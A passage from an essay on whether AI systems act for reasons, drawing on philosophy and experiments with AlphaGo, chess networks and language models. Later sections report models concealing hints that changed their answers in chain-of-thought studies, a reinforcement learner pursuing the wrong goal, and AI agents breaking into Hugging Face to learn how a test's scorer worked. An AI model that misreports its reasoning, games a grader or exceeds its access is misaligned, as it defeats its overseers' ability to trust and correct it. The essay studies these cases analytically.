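But such a fall doesn't show what the program had hoped for. If the chess player's opponent captures her knight, she is disappointed about the rook in particular. A program whose estimate drops from 0.8 to 0.3 may have nothing that connects the drop to the rook. Ashton and Franklin themselves conclude that model-free programs may count as intentional only when we consider them together with the environment they learned in. They add that a program without a model would struggle to explain its actions.

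Their argument is therefore compatible with Butlin's. He also counts model-free learners as agents. Singh reads Anscombe as allowing that a person can act intentionally for no reason. A model-free chess program might intend to win even if no feature of the position is its reason for choosing a particular move.

### Railton: evaluating what one predicts

If forward search is important for acting for reasons, we would expect people to do something like it too. The American philosopher Peter Railton argues that they do. *Affective Control of Action* (Hochstetter and Wong, 2017) sets out four problems that Railton thinks any account of acting for a reason must solve. One is the climber whose frightening thought loosens his grip. Another is a regress, because guiding your behaviour by a reason looks like something you do for a reason, which would then need guidance of its own. The other two are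 to explain how people respond to reasons without deliberating, as in fast chess, and what distinguishes a person's real reason from one she invents afterwards.

Railton's solution is the affective system, by which he means a network of brain areas involved in emotion and reward. He thinks it models and evaluates situations, actions and outcomes, and that these evaluations can guide action with or without deliberation. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, cites Railton's paper to support the claim that people are themselves reinforcement learners, although Sripada regards this as an open empirical question.

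A search program shows how a system might avoid the regress. The program follows a rule to explore next the move with the highest score, and it doesn't need a reason for following that rule. The predicted capture can therefore guide the program's choice without the program first deciding to be guided by it.

The search also differs from the climber's case in a way that matters for step (3) of the argument. The climber's thought would have frightened him into letting go whether or not letting go served his wishes. In the search, the capture influences the choice through how well it turns out, so if taking the rook allowed checkmate, the same process would count that line against the knight move. Brewer objected that the reason-giving relation played no causal role in the climber's slip, but something very like that relation causes the search's choice.

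Hochstetter and Wong object to Railton that philosophers in Anscombe's tradition would reject all four problems, because these philosophers don't think of action as movement caused by mental states. They also object that emotions affect behaviour in ways that need not derive from evaluations. A frightened animal may freeze, for example, with stiff muscles and a slower heartbeat. Finally, if responding to reasons requires simulating outcomes with an internal model, they see no reason to think that only the affective system can do it. This last objection helps the case for machines, since it suggests that a system without emotions could have the kind of control that Railton considers important.

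They also object that identifying a structure that controls behaviour doesn't explain how action is something an agent actively does. We can raise the same objection about AlphaGo, where one network supplies priors, another estimates values, and the search counts visits. In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) imagines a computer with belief-like and desire-like states, in which chance partly determines whether a desire takes effect. She questions whether the computer *itself* controls its behaviour or is merely the place where these causes operate. Adding randomness certainly wouldn't give the computer control, so the noise in AlphaGo Zero's self-play doesn't make it any more of an agent.

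Butlin would reply that goals belong to whole systems, because only a whole system interacts with its environment over an episode. For example, AlphaGo as a whole plays Go, rather than its value network. This is a better answer to the question of who made the move than to O'Brien's question about control. But human brains also have parts that do different jobs, and we don't usually conclude from this that a human player didn't make the move.

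### Habit or skill?

In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer use the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between habit and skill to discuss responsiveness to reasons. A habit, such as a dog's sitting on command, produces much the same behaviour each time. A skill, such as mountaineering, requires people to adapt to new difficulties and learn from what they have just done. Kasirzadeh and McGeer think that skilled people come to recognise features of a situation as reasons, which lets them benefit from criticism and explain what they are doing.

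Kasirzadeh and McGeer think a rule-based chess program has neither habits nor skills. Its ability to play is more like the fragility of a glass, because the program doesn't develop it through practice and won't learn to counter a strategy that keeps beating it. Reinforcement learners do acquire their abilities through feedback. Kasirzadeh and McGeer compare the abilities of simple ones to habits and those of advanced ones, such as Go programs, to skills. But they call these abilities "blended", because a trained program doesn't get worse without practice, its builders can copy its abilities directly to another machine, and it may fail after small changes in conditions that wouldn't trouble a person.

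Kasirzadeh and McGeer's complaint about the rule-based program also applies to AlphaGo Zero once its training has stopped. If someone finds a strategy that beats it, it may lose to the same strategy again tomorrow. Its play is more flexible than a habit because it searches, and what it finds in one line of play affects which lines it examines later. Each attempt modifies the next, as Ryle required, but only until the program plays its move. The conventional chess program also searches, so Kasirzadeh and McGeer probably underestimate it.

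They leave open whether advanced reinforcement learners can be reasons-responsive. A program might get better at a game without understanding why one strategy works better than another, and they think this plausibly differs from real responsiveness only in degree. On their account, the most responsive systems would explicitly represent their reasons. AlphaZero already does part of what reasons-responsiveness requires, because it would play differently if the rook stood on another square. We do not yet know whether it also recognises the capture as a reason.

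### Does the reason have to stand out?

Mark Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) offers a way to recognise a reason without making a judgement about it. Schroeder describes a desire as a disposition to find certain considerations salient. If Ronnie wants to dance, the fact that there will be dancing at tonight's party holds his attention and prompts him to go. On this view, Ronnie can take the dancing as a reason just by responding to it in this way, without thinking "this is a reason".

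A prior makes some moves stand out to the search, but it doesn't pick out anything good about them. Ronnie is struck by the dancing, which is something good about going to the party. A high prior for the knight move draws the search to the move itself, before the search has found anything good about it. It is as if the party kept coming to Ronnie's mind for no apparent reason. The prior also prompts the search only to examine the move, not to make it, as a reason would.

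The comparison works better further down the tree. Once the search has found the capture of the rook, the good results from that line lead the program to visit it more often. They also raise the knight move's average, which makes the program more likely to play that move. The capture therefore both attracts further examination and favours the move that leads to it, as Schroeder's account requires. Considerations against the move can also attract examination, since a reply that wins the knight will get many visits and lower the move's average.

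If salience means helping to direct what a program examines and does, then the predicted outcomes in a search are salient. Someone could object that nothing strikes a program as salient, because being struck by something is an experience. That may be right, but then the objection is about consciousness and not the structure of the search.

### Does the agent have to judge that it is a reason?

Philosophers who agree with Scanlon may require a judgement that the fork counts in favour of the move, as well as salience. No part of AlphaZero is an obvious candidate for this judgement. The knight move's average of 0.50 might amount to a verdict on the move, but a judgement about a reason has to relate two things, the capture and the move it supports. The tree does relate them, since the capture lies on a branch that begins with the knight move, and its result affects the move's average. But nothing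 in the program represents the capture as counting in favour of the move.

O'Brien illustrates the same requirement with a cat that is stalking a pigeon, notices a large dog nearby, and retreats. She supposes that the cat finds the dog threatening but can't judge that the dog would make the pursuit a mistake, so it doesn't treat the dog as a reason. She contrasts the cat with a hungry child who reaches for an apple, sees that it belongs to her friend, thinks taking it would be wrong, and decides to leave it.

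O'Brien considers two capacities that separate the child from the cat: recognising reasons as reasons, and deciding between courses of action that seem open. She thinks these could distinguish kinds of intentional agents, with the cat still counting as one. Like the child, AlphaZero compares several options before choosing one, which O'Brien supposes the cat can't do. But it has no more idea than the cat of what a reason is.

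If acting for a reason requires the concept of a reason, then AlphaZero doesn't act for reasons. But this requirement seems too strong, since it also excludes dogs and small children. On the weaker requirement, the capture only has to *seem* to count in favour of the move. A favourable result comes fairly close to that, because it pushes the program towards the move but later visits can outweigh it.

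### Four systems compared

The table shows how these tests apply to AlphaGo Zero, the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search, Leela's policy network with search switched off, and an ordinary thermostat.

| System | Learned from rewards over whole games? | Predicts outcomes when choosing? | Do promising outcomes attract further examination? | Judges that something is a reason? |
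|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Searchless chess network | No | Not established | No | No evidence |
| Leela's policy network | Indirectly | Yes, in difficult puzzles | Not established | No evidence |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |

AlphaGo Zero has the best claim to act for reasons. It is an agent on Butlin's view, it predicts what its moves would lead to, and its evaluations of those predictions guide its choice. It can still count as acting for reasons even though most of the lines it searches stop before the end of the game, where it relies on the value network's estimate. Human players also calculate a few moves ahead and trust their feeling that the resulting position is good, and we still say that they played the first move in order to reach that position.

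The searchless network learned to estimate how highly Stockfish would rate each move, which makes it an imitation in Butlin's sense. It has no reward, so even Ashton and Franklin's argument doesn't imply that it intends to win. It may play a knight fork *because* the fork wins a rook, in the sense that this is why Stockfish rated such moves highly, but that is only an explanatory reason. *Two kinds of purposive action* distinguishes actions done for reasons from unreflective actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable. The network's moves fit the second description better, unless experiments show that it also looks ahead.

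Leela's policy network is the most difficult case of the four. Interventions have shown that it represents a future move and that this representation affects which move it ranks first. So it seems to have a consideration in favor of the move, even though no programmer wrote a search into the network. Whether it has a goal is less clear, because it is trained to match the results of a search. Butlin wouldn't count a language model as an agent if it learned to examine possible continuations only to predict the next word better. Leela's network might likewise look ahead only to predict the search's results.

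But that search favors moves that lead to wins, and the network normally helps the search find them. As part of the complete program, then, the network looks ahead in order to win. On its own, it has something like a reason for choosing the move, but it's unclear whether it has the goal that would make this a reason *for the network*. The evidence that two lines compete inside the network strengthens the case that it chooses, but doesn't settle what goal the choice serves.

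An ordinary thermostat fails every test, since it turns on the heating at a fixed temperature without predicting anything. A better one might learn by reward to keep a house comfortable at low cost, model how quickly each room warms up, and search through possible heating schedules before choosing one. It would pass the same tests as AlphaGo Zero. Anyone who takes this as proof that the tests are too easy would have to say what the improved thermostat lacks. It isn't enough to say that it is only a thermostat, because the ordinary thermostat's way of choosing is what made it clear that it doesn't act for reasons, and the improved one chooses differently.

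## How can one tell for which reason a system acted?

A knight move looks the same on the board whether the player chose it to fork two pieces or to open a line for a bishop. Even if Davidson was right that the player's reason is the one that caused the move, an investigator still needs a way to identify it. She can change the situation and see whether the agent acts differently, or ask the agent why it acted. The first method suits programs well, because she can give a program the same position a thousand times and it need not remember earlier attempts. Language models now make it possible to use the second method on programs too.

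### Giving the agent the outcome for free

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn the first method into a definition. By their definition, an agent acts to bring about an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were certain to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. She would no longer want to water them if they were going to grow anyway, so her reason for watering them is to make them grow.

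One can separate an agent's goals from the side effects of its action by asking whether it would still want to act if a given outcome were going to happen anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want to light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. So he acts to get the money, not to destroy the car.

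The formal version uses a *structural causal influence model*. This is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a rule that fixes each variable's value from its causes. It includes the agent's decision, events that depend on chance, and a *utility*, U, which measures how good the result is for the agent. A *policy* specifies what the agent does given what it observes, and a *setting* is one way the chance events could turn out. Suppose the agent follows policy π. It does so in order to bring about the outcomes Y, in the settings W, if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

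**E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed in W]**

and nothing can be dropped from Y or W without making this false. E[U] is the utility the agent expects on average. "Y fixed in W" means that in those settings Y turns out as it would have under π, although the agent follows π′. So the left side is what the agent expects from its own policy, and the right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the alternative came with Y for free.

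The requirement that nothing can be dropped excludes Alice's car from Bob's reasons. The inequality holds if we fix both the insurance money and the car, but it also holds if we fix only the money. The requirement on settings excludes outcomes that happen by luck. Suppose a program recommends videos to keep people watching, and a user falls asleep with the app running. The program does not intend to keep that user "watching", because that would have happened whatever it recommended.

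To identify an agent's intentions, the diagram has to show the world as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in its own model, its decision causes that outcome. This correctly implies that when the beginner made a fork without noticing it, the fork can't have been her reason, because it wasn't in her model.

### Was it the queen?

Suppose a chess program plays move A, which wins the opponent's queen, and rates its chance of victory after A at 0.80. It rates the best alternative, B, at 0.55. We can test whether it played A for the queen by asking what B would be worth if B also won the queen. For instance, we could play B, take the opponent's queen off the board, and let the program search again.

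If B rises to 0.80, then B with the queen is as good as A, and winning the queen was the program's reason for choosing A. If B rises only to 0.60, the queen accounts for 0.05 of the 0.25 difference, so something else about A must matter too.

If A also exposes the opponent's king, we can change B so that it does too. If that change alone raises B to 0.65, and adding the queen raises it to 0.80, the program played A for both reasons. But if the exposed king alone raises B to 0.80, the definition doesn't count the queen as a reason, just as it didn't count the car. That seems too strict, since the program rated B a little higher with the queen than without it. Reasons have weights, which a yes-or-no definition hides, so we may learn more from the size of each rise than from the final answer.

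The ratings also have to be the program's own. If a stronger program rates B with the queen at 0.80, this suggests the queen was a good reason to play A, but the program that played A may have undervalued queens. The answer also always depends on which alternative A is compared with. If a third move, C, also wins the queen and gets 0.75, the queen can explain why the program preferred A to B but not why it preferred A to C.

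A bigger difficulty is that taking a queen off the board differs from winning it in play. Move A might win the queen at the cost of a knight, or the queen might have been shielding its own king, so that removing it makes B look better than it should. In the diagrams, one can fix a single variable and leave the rest alone, but changing one feature of a chess position often changes others, so two reasonable ways of "giving B the queen" could produce 0.80 and 0.60.

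### Trying it on real systems

We can't directly observe what most systems expect from each option, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version, in which we fix the outcome in the agent's actual environment and see whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, it intended the outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that acts optimally under every such change and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

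They first apply this to two programs that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the right-hand end, so getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for running there. The other program had trained with coins in many places. When the coin was directly in front of it, it no longer headed for the end, so it had intended to get the coin. On a level with the coin at the far right, nobody could have told the two programs apart by watching where they ran.

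Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 said yes to the aspirin, provided he wasn't allergic. By the behavioural test, its first answer was meant to get him to seek help. In another exchange, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple, and stopped once the user mentioned a banana.

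The test went wrong in the most instructive exchange. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text *in order to* teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the text with explosives until the user named one, or that the extra sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive. The paper's exchanges are also single examples without success rates, so they illustrate the method more than they establish anything about GPT-4.

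Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, show more fully what repeated runs can reveal. They asked the language model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company whose files showed that its main client was using its product for mass surveillance. Kimi disclosed concerns in the email in 65% of runs, compared with 0% when the files contained nothing worrying. They then removed possible reasons for disclosure. Removing the ethical content cut the rate to 35%, an effect about three times as large as that of any other single change. Removing several factors together cut it to about 3%.

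So ethical concern seems to have been Kimi's biggest reason, but not its only one. The rate was 88% when the email was going to the company's board, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. If only the surveillance mattered, a regulator would be an obvious recipient, so the recipient's financial stake in the company seems to have mattered too.

### What the test leaves open

The behavioural test is very easy to pass, as Ward and colleagues recognise. A thermostat would leave the heating off if the room were certain to be warm anyway, so by this test it turns the heating on in order to warm the room. The test is therefore better for identifying *which* reason a system acted for, once we have grounds for thinking it acts for reasons, than for establishing whether it does.

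The test also fails to rule out cases in which a reason causes behavior in the wrong way. Both versions would count the slip of Davidson's climber as intended. If he had been certain to be rid of the other man's weight anyway, holding on would have suited him just as well, and he would not have had the frightening thought that loosened his grip. Both versions compare policies, and so assume that what the agent did was a choice.

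The test can also be impossible to run for more ordinary reasons. We can't return Lee Sedol to the moment before he played move 78, with no memory of having played it. We can ask him what he would have done, but we would then have to check his answer too. With programs, there are usually too many combinations to test. Ward and colleagues say it is infeasible to check every set of outcomes that might have been the CoinRun program's aim, and a language model in conversation has many more possible aims.

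### Asking the system

John Hooker thinks that giving reasons is central to being an agent. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker 2018), which he later developed into a joint paper with Tae Wan Kim, defines an action as behaviour that has two kinds of explanation. One describes the mechanism, such as neurons or an algorithm. The other presents the behaviour as the result of deliberation in which the agent gives reasons for it. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only the first kind, while holding your breath to stop the hiccups has both.

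Hooker imagines a household robot that has left the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, the robot replies that its joints are starting to rust and that water would make them worse. Asked how it knows, it says its mechanic found the rust at a check-up and advised it to avoid water until he could apply a coating. Hooker says that if the owner can routinely talk with the robot in this way, she can rationally regard it as an agent, even if she knows its program well enough to predict everything it does. The reasons need not be good, but they must be coherent and reasonable to attribute to the robot.

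Hooker goes on to argue that unethical behaviour is not action. Someone who lies because it is convenient is committed to everyone's lying when it is convenient, but then nobody would believe the lies and lying would stop being convenient. Hooker concludes that the liar's reasons contradict themselves and so can't explain what he did. That seems wrong as an account of why people act, because convenience still explains the lie even though the liar may be unable to want everyone to follow his policy.

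The household robot raises a more practical worry, which is that its explanations may not reflect how it chose its actions. We could attach a language model to AlphaGo and have it comment sensibly on each move without access to the search. Its explanations might be coherent and convincing, but they would have no more connection to AlphaGo's choices than a spectator's guesses. Hooker requires that it be reasonable to attribute the stated reasons to the machine. That depends on whether those reasons had anything to do with the behaviour, which we can't tell from conversation alone.

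### Does the written reasoning mention the hint?

Many language models now write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before answering. To test this reasoning, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

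Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025. According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Where reinforcement learning had made models exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes this increase to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. The higher figures therefore don't show that models have become more candid.

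The results also depend on how acknowledgements are identified. For the main figures, another language model judged whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint. A second method counted any match for telltale words as an acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. The table shows the share of changed answers in which each method found an acknowledgement.

| Hint | Main judge | Word search first |
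|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The grading system expects this" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the professor row, the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judge rated it as relying on the professor's opinion in only about half the cases. One can mention a consideration without giving it as one's reason, as when a chess player remarks that her move attacks a rook but says she played it to protect a pawn. A word search can show only that a consideration was mentioned.

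Some of the unacknowledged hints may have had no effect. Young compared one run with the hint to one without it, and on a hard question any small change in wording might have led an unsure model to the same answer. On the other hand, readers who see only the final answer learn much less than one would expect from these figures. By a rough word count, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young calls this suppression, but some of the gap may exist because final answers are short.

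A hint is also unusually easy to leave out, since a model can follow it without any reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. If a model can solve a long problem only by writing down the intermediate steps, the steps are part of how it reaches the answer. But the same review cites evidence that models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer. The text written after that point can't have led them to the answer.

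Other experiments come closer to Ward and colleagues' question by testing whether models can tell what would have changed their answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own classification of it would change, then checked whether the classification changed. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Young, by contrast, found no clear relation between size and acknowledging hints, so knowing what would change one's answer may be a different ability from reporting what did change it.

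*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a second model as the judge. The second model sees a question and the first model's answer, and predicts how the first model will answer altered versions of the question. The measure is

**gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it**

The paper reports that models' explanations help, which they should not do if they are just pleasing stories. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), this evaluation covered 18 leading models, but no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of such tests for its own models.

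An explanation can help with prediction and still omit something important. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts into a model's reasoning, for example that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The inserted thoughts affected the answers, but the models did not disclose this.

### People do it too

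In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution is to fix a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier gave them a hint by brushing against a cord, as if by accident, so that it swayed. Many of them soon found the solution, but most did not mention the swaying cord when he asked how they had thought of it.

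In one experiment reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly all of them denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would.

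The reasons the shoppers gave do not explain their choices. The knit that a shopper praised in the right-hand pair was the same in all the others, just as a model that defends answer C with an argument from chemistry had the same chemistry available when it chose B. This holds even if the shoppers did not misreport their reasons by leaving out the position of the stockings. Position may have been only an explanatory reason, since they did not take being on the right as a point in a pair's favour. Some hints may likewise push a model towards an answer without the model's treating them as evidence for it.

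The tasks in these experiments differ too much for a fair comparison of how often people and models get their reasons wrong. But the experiments do show that Hooker can't require a perfect record without disqualifying people. A more sensible requirement is that an agent's account of its reasons should usually match how it would act without them. In everyday life, people meet this requirement well enough for others to rely on their explanations. Current models meet it on some questions but not on others, and it is hard to tell which from the explanation alone.

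Investigators had to judge motives in this way after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Working with the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. However, they could not run the main model again and relied heavily on error-prone AI agents to analyse the records. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra says that the agents carried on after they had found the answers, which supports this conclusion under Ward and colleagues' test.

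## Do a goal set by others and a lack of consciousness rule out acting for reasons?

Investigators who try to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face assume that the agents had reasons. Some critics think no existing AI system has reasons of its own, however it works inside. Some of them say that a system's goals, and therefore its reasons, belong to the people who made it. Others say that only a conscious being can have reasons.

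### Whose goal is it?

DeepMind built AlphaGo to win at Go. AlphaGo didn't choose that goal and can't give it up. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that AI systems are tools that carry out a purpose someone else has set. He thinks an agent needs an intention of its own, an internal representation of its situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, and a moment of conscious decision. He says a chatbot's answers vary only because its developers built in some randomness.

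Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, likewise defines artificial agency as behaviour that looks goal-directed but comes from objectives that people programmed or trained into the system. He compares AI systems to Talos, the artificial guardian of Greek myth, and concludes that the people who design them and delegate tasks to them remain responsible for what the systems do.

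Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) develop the objection in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They count even a bacterium as an agent, because it keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. But they think the goal-directedness of a reinforcement learning program is more apparent than real, because its designers' objective confines it so rigidly. They compare current AI systems to people who had an oppressive upbringing, since training imposes "values" that the systems can't examine or revise.

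Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, asks why we should think an artifact could ever act of its own accord if its design completely determines its purpose. A sceptic would say that a Mars rover only extends the agency of the engineers who built it, and that its agency derives from theirs, much as Searle thinks a program's meaning derives from people.

In the strongest version of this objection, the sceptic can accept that AlphaZero represents a knight fork and looks ahead to capturing the rook. But the fork counts in favour of the knight move only because it helps to win, and winning is the goal only because the makers wanted a program that wins. The sceptic concludes that any reason for the move ultimately belongs to the makers.

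### What the makers did not supply

Berkich replies to the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who argued in 1981 that computers can't act. Part of her argument was that a machine only applies specified rules to its input. Berkich compares a machine like that to a wind-up toy car that comes with notched plastic disks. As a disk rotates, each notch turns the car's wheels, so whoever carves the notches determines the route.

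He points out that many machines aren't like this. A car with a sensor could cut a new notch whenever it met an obstacle, and a car that learned could recut its disk if a route took it further from its goal. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, and the rovers mapped the ground and compared possible routes before setting off.

This is a good answer about how the system pursues its goal, but the engineers still chose that goal. AlphaGo Zero likewise discovered its strategy by playing against itself, but DeepMind supplied the rules and made winning the goal.

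However, a reason for making a particular move is largely about how to reach the goal. DeepMind had reasons to build a program that wins, but those weren't reasons to put a stone on one point rather than another. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes one of AlphaGo's creators as saying that the team had no idea what moves it would come up with, and that the moves were "out of our hands". No engineer at DeepMind chose move 37, so if there was a reason for playing it, that reason was AlphaGo's.

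The sceptic also confuses where a goal came from with whether it guides the system now. Suppose everyone at DeepMind had started hoping, halfway through the match in Seoul, that Lee Sedol would win. Unless they interfered with the program, AlphaGo would have kept playing to win, because its choices depended on its own search and estimates.

A system's goal can also differ from the one its makers rewarded. The CoinRun program, for example, was rewarded for getting the coin, but it ran to the end of the level even when the coin was right in front of it. So we can't work out what a system is trying to do just from what its makers rewarded.

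Rehak's other requirements are less of a problem for game-playing programs than he suggests. The interventions showed that Othello-GPT and Leela's network have internal representations that affect their outputs. It also doesn't matter much if a program always makes the same move in the same position, since a chess player who would take the rook every time doesn't have a worse reason than one who would take it only on most days.

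### Evolution and upbringing

People didn't choose their most basic goals either. Evolution gave them hunger and fear, and parents and teachers influenced much of what they came to want later. A man who eats because he is hungry still acts for a reason of his own, even though his hunger is a product of evolution.

Someone can act for her own reasons even if another person deliberately gave her the goal she is pursuing. Suppose a father who wants a champion in the family brings up his daughter to care about chess more than anything else. When she forks the king and rook, she does it to win the rook. Her father's ambition helps to explain why she plays chess, but it isn't her reason for moving the knight. So a sceptic can't rule out that AlphaGo acts for reasons just by pointing out that its designers had intentions, whereas natural selection has none.

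Baker herself later wrote that being made for a purpose doesn't make an artifact deficient. Berkich quotes her examples of things that are hard to classify as artifacts or natural objects, such as rats with implanted electrodes that direct their movements. These rats are living animals, yet a rat that turns left because of its electrodes seems to act less of its own accord than a rover that chooses its route.

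The comparison with upbringing is imperfect. The daughter had some wants before her father began, and she may one day ask whether chess is worth so much of her life. A program may have no goals before its training and no way of questioning them afterwards. But a newborn baby's first wants didn't depend on earlier wants either, and being able to question a goal is different from being able to act on it.

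The bacterium that Formosa and colleagues describe didn't choose survival as its goal and can't question it. They could reply that the bacterium at least keeps itself alive, while losing a game does AlphaGo no harm. That difference may well matter to whether AlphaGo has interests, but it matters less to whether AlphaGo has reasons, because people can act for reasons in pursuit of goals that do them no good. A gambler trying to win back his losses has reasons for his bets, even if that goal is ruining him.

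Their comparison with an oppressive upbringing also doesn't support the conclusion that AI systems lack reasons. A woman whose parents raised her to obey her husband might start cooking at five because he will be home at six. Her upbringing may well make her less free, but his arrival at six is still her reason for starting at five.

### Was the victory AlphaGo's own?

In *Artificial achievements*, Kieval argues that AlphaGo's victory over Lee has the essential features of an achievement, as Gwen Bradford describes them in *Achievement* (2015). He thinks we can attribute this achievement directly to AlphaGo. Part of his case is that systems like AlphaGo often succeed by new and insightful methods that even their designers can't decipher.

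DeepMind's team also achieved something by building the program, but that doesn't make the victory theirs alone. A coach can deserve a lot of credit for training a champion without having won the champion's games.

Kieval's argument counters the claim that everything AlphaGo did was its makers' doing. It doesn't by itself show that AlphaGo acted for reasons, since we can also attribute the destruction of a bridge to a flood, which doesn't act for reasons. To show that AlphaGo did, we also need evidence about how it chose its moves, such as how predicted outcomes affected its search.

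That evidence is easy to exaggerate. The Prindle Institute quotes Silver of DeepMind as saying that AlphaGo discovered move 37 for itself, through "introspection and analysis". "Analysis" is fair, but "introspection" is misleading because AlphaGo was examining positions on the board, not its own thinking.

Kieval also raises the possibility that artificial achievements have no value. Bradford holds that achievements are valuable in themselves because they involve exercising distinctively human capacities, which AlphaGo presumably doesn't have. If so, AlphaGo could have won the match in its own right without deserving admiration for it.

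### Reasons without autonomy

The objection is much stronger if it is about *autonomy*, or self-government. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, considers an algorithm that can only play chess. She says that if it morally opposed its work and could act differently from how it was programmed, it could at least shut itself off in protest. Existing game programs can't do that, because they have no way to consider whether winning is worthwhile.

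Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, describes an account by the philosopher Margaret Boden on which autonomy comes in degrees. She looks at three things:

1. how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour;
2. how far those mechanisms arose within the agent instead of coming from an outside design;
3. how far the agent can reflect on them and change them.

AlphaGo Zero does well on the first measure because it learned from its own games. It does moderately well on the second, since nobody wrote its strategies but engineers designed its training. It fails the third. Wheeler thinks full autonomy requires more, including a life plan of one's own that one can revise in light of experience.

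Acting for a reason requires much less than autonomy. Formosa and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz about a man stuck in a pit, whose only choice is whether to drink a drop of water now or later. They rightly deny that he is autonomous. But if he saves the water because he expects to be thirstier tomorrow, he has acted for a reason. AlphaGo's choices are also very limited, since it can only choose moves in a game it can't leave, but it could still have a reason for choosing one move over another.

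Radanliev can also be right that designers remain responsible for what their systems do, even if those systems act for reasons. If someone trains a dog to attack strangers, the dog may bite for a reason and the trainer is still to blame. Véliz worries that treating algorithms as moral agents will let the people behind them escape responsibility. That is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it isn't evidence that algorithms don't act for reasons.

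### Does an intention need an "I"?

Baker's 1981 argument also depended on self-consciousness. She held that to intend to do something is to think "I shall do this" and endorse the thought. No description can replace "I" in that thought. Oedipus, for example, can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is demanding his own capture. Baker thought no amount of information about itself from the outside could give a machine the thought "I".

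Berkich replies that her requirement is too strong even for people. He imagines a caveman called Thog who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and scrambles up a tree. If Thog first had to think and endorse "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger", he might not survive. Davidson's account doesn't mention any such thought. It does require Thog to believe that climbing will get him away. Berkich argues that Thog only needs to represent himself to believe this, and that he can do so without self-consciousness.

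A game-playing program already does something like this, because its search has to distinguish its own moves from its opponent's. Baker later allowed for a simpler first-person perspective in animals. Her example is a dog that wants a bone, knows where it buried the bone, and digs there. The dog acts from its own point of view without a concept of itself.

### Véliz's moral zombies

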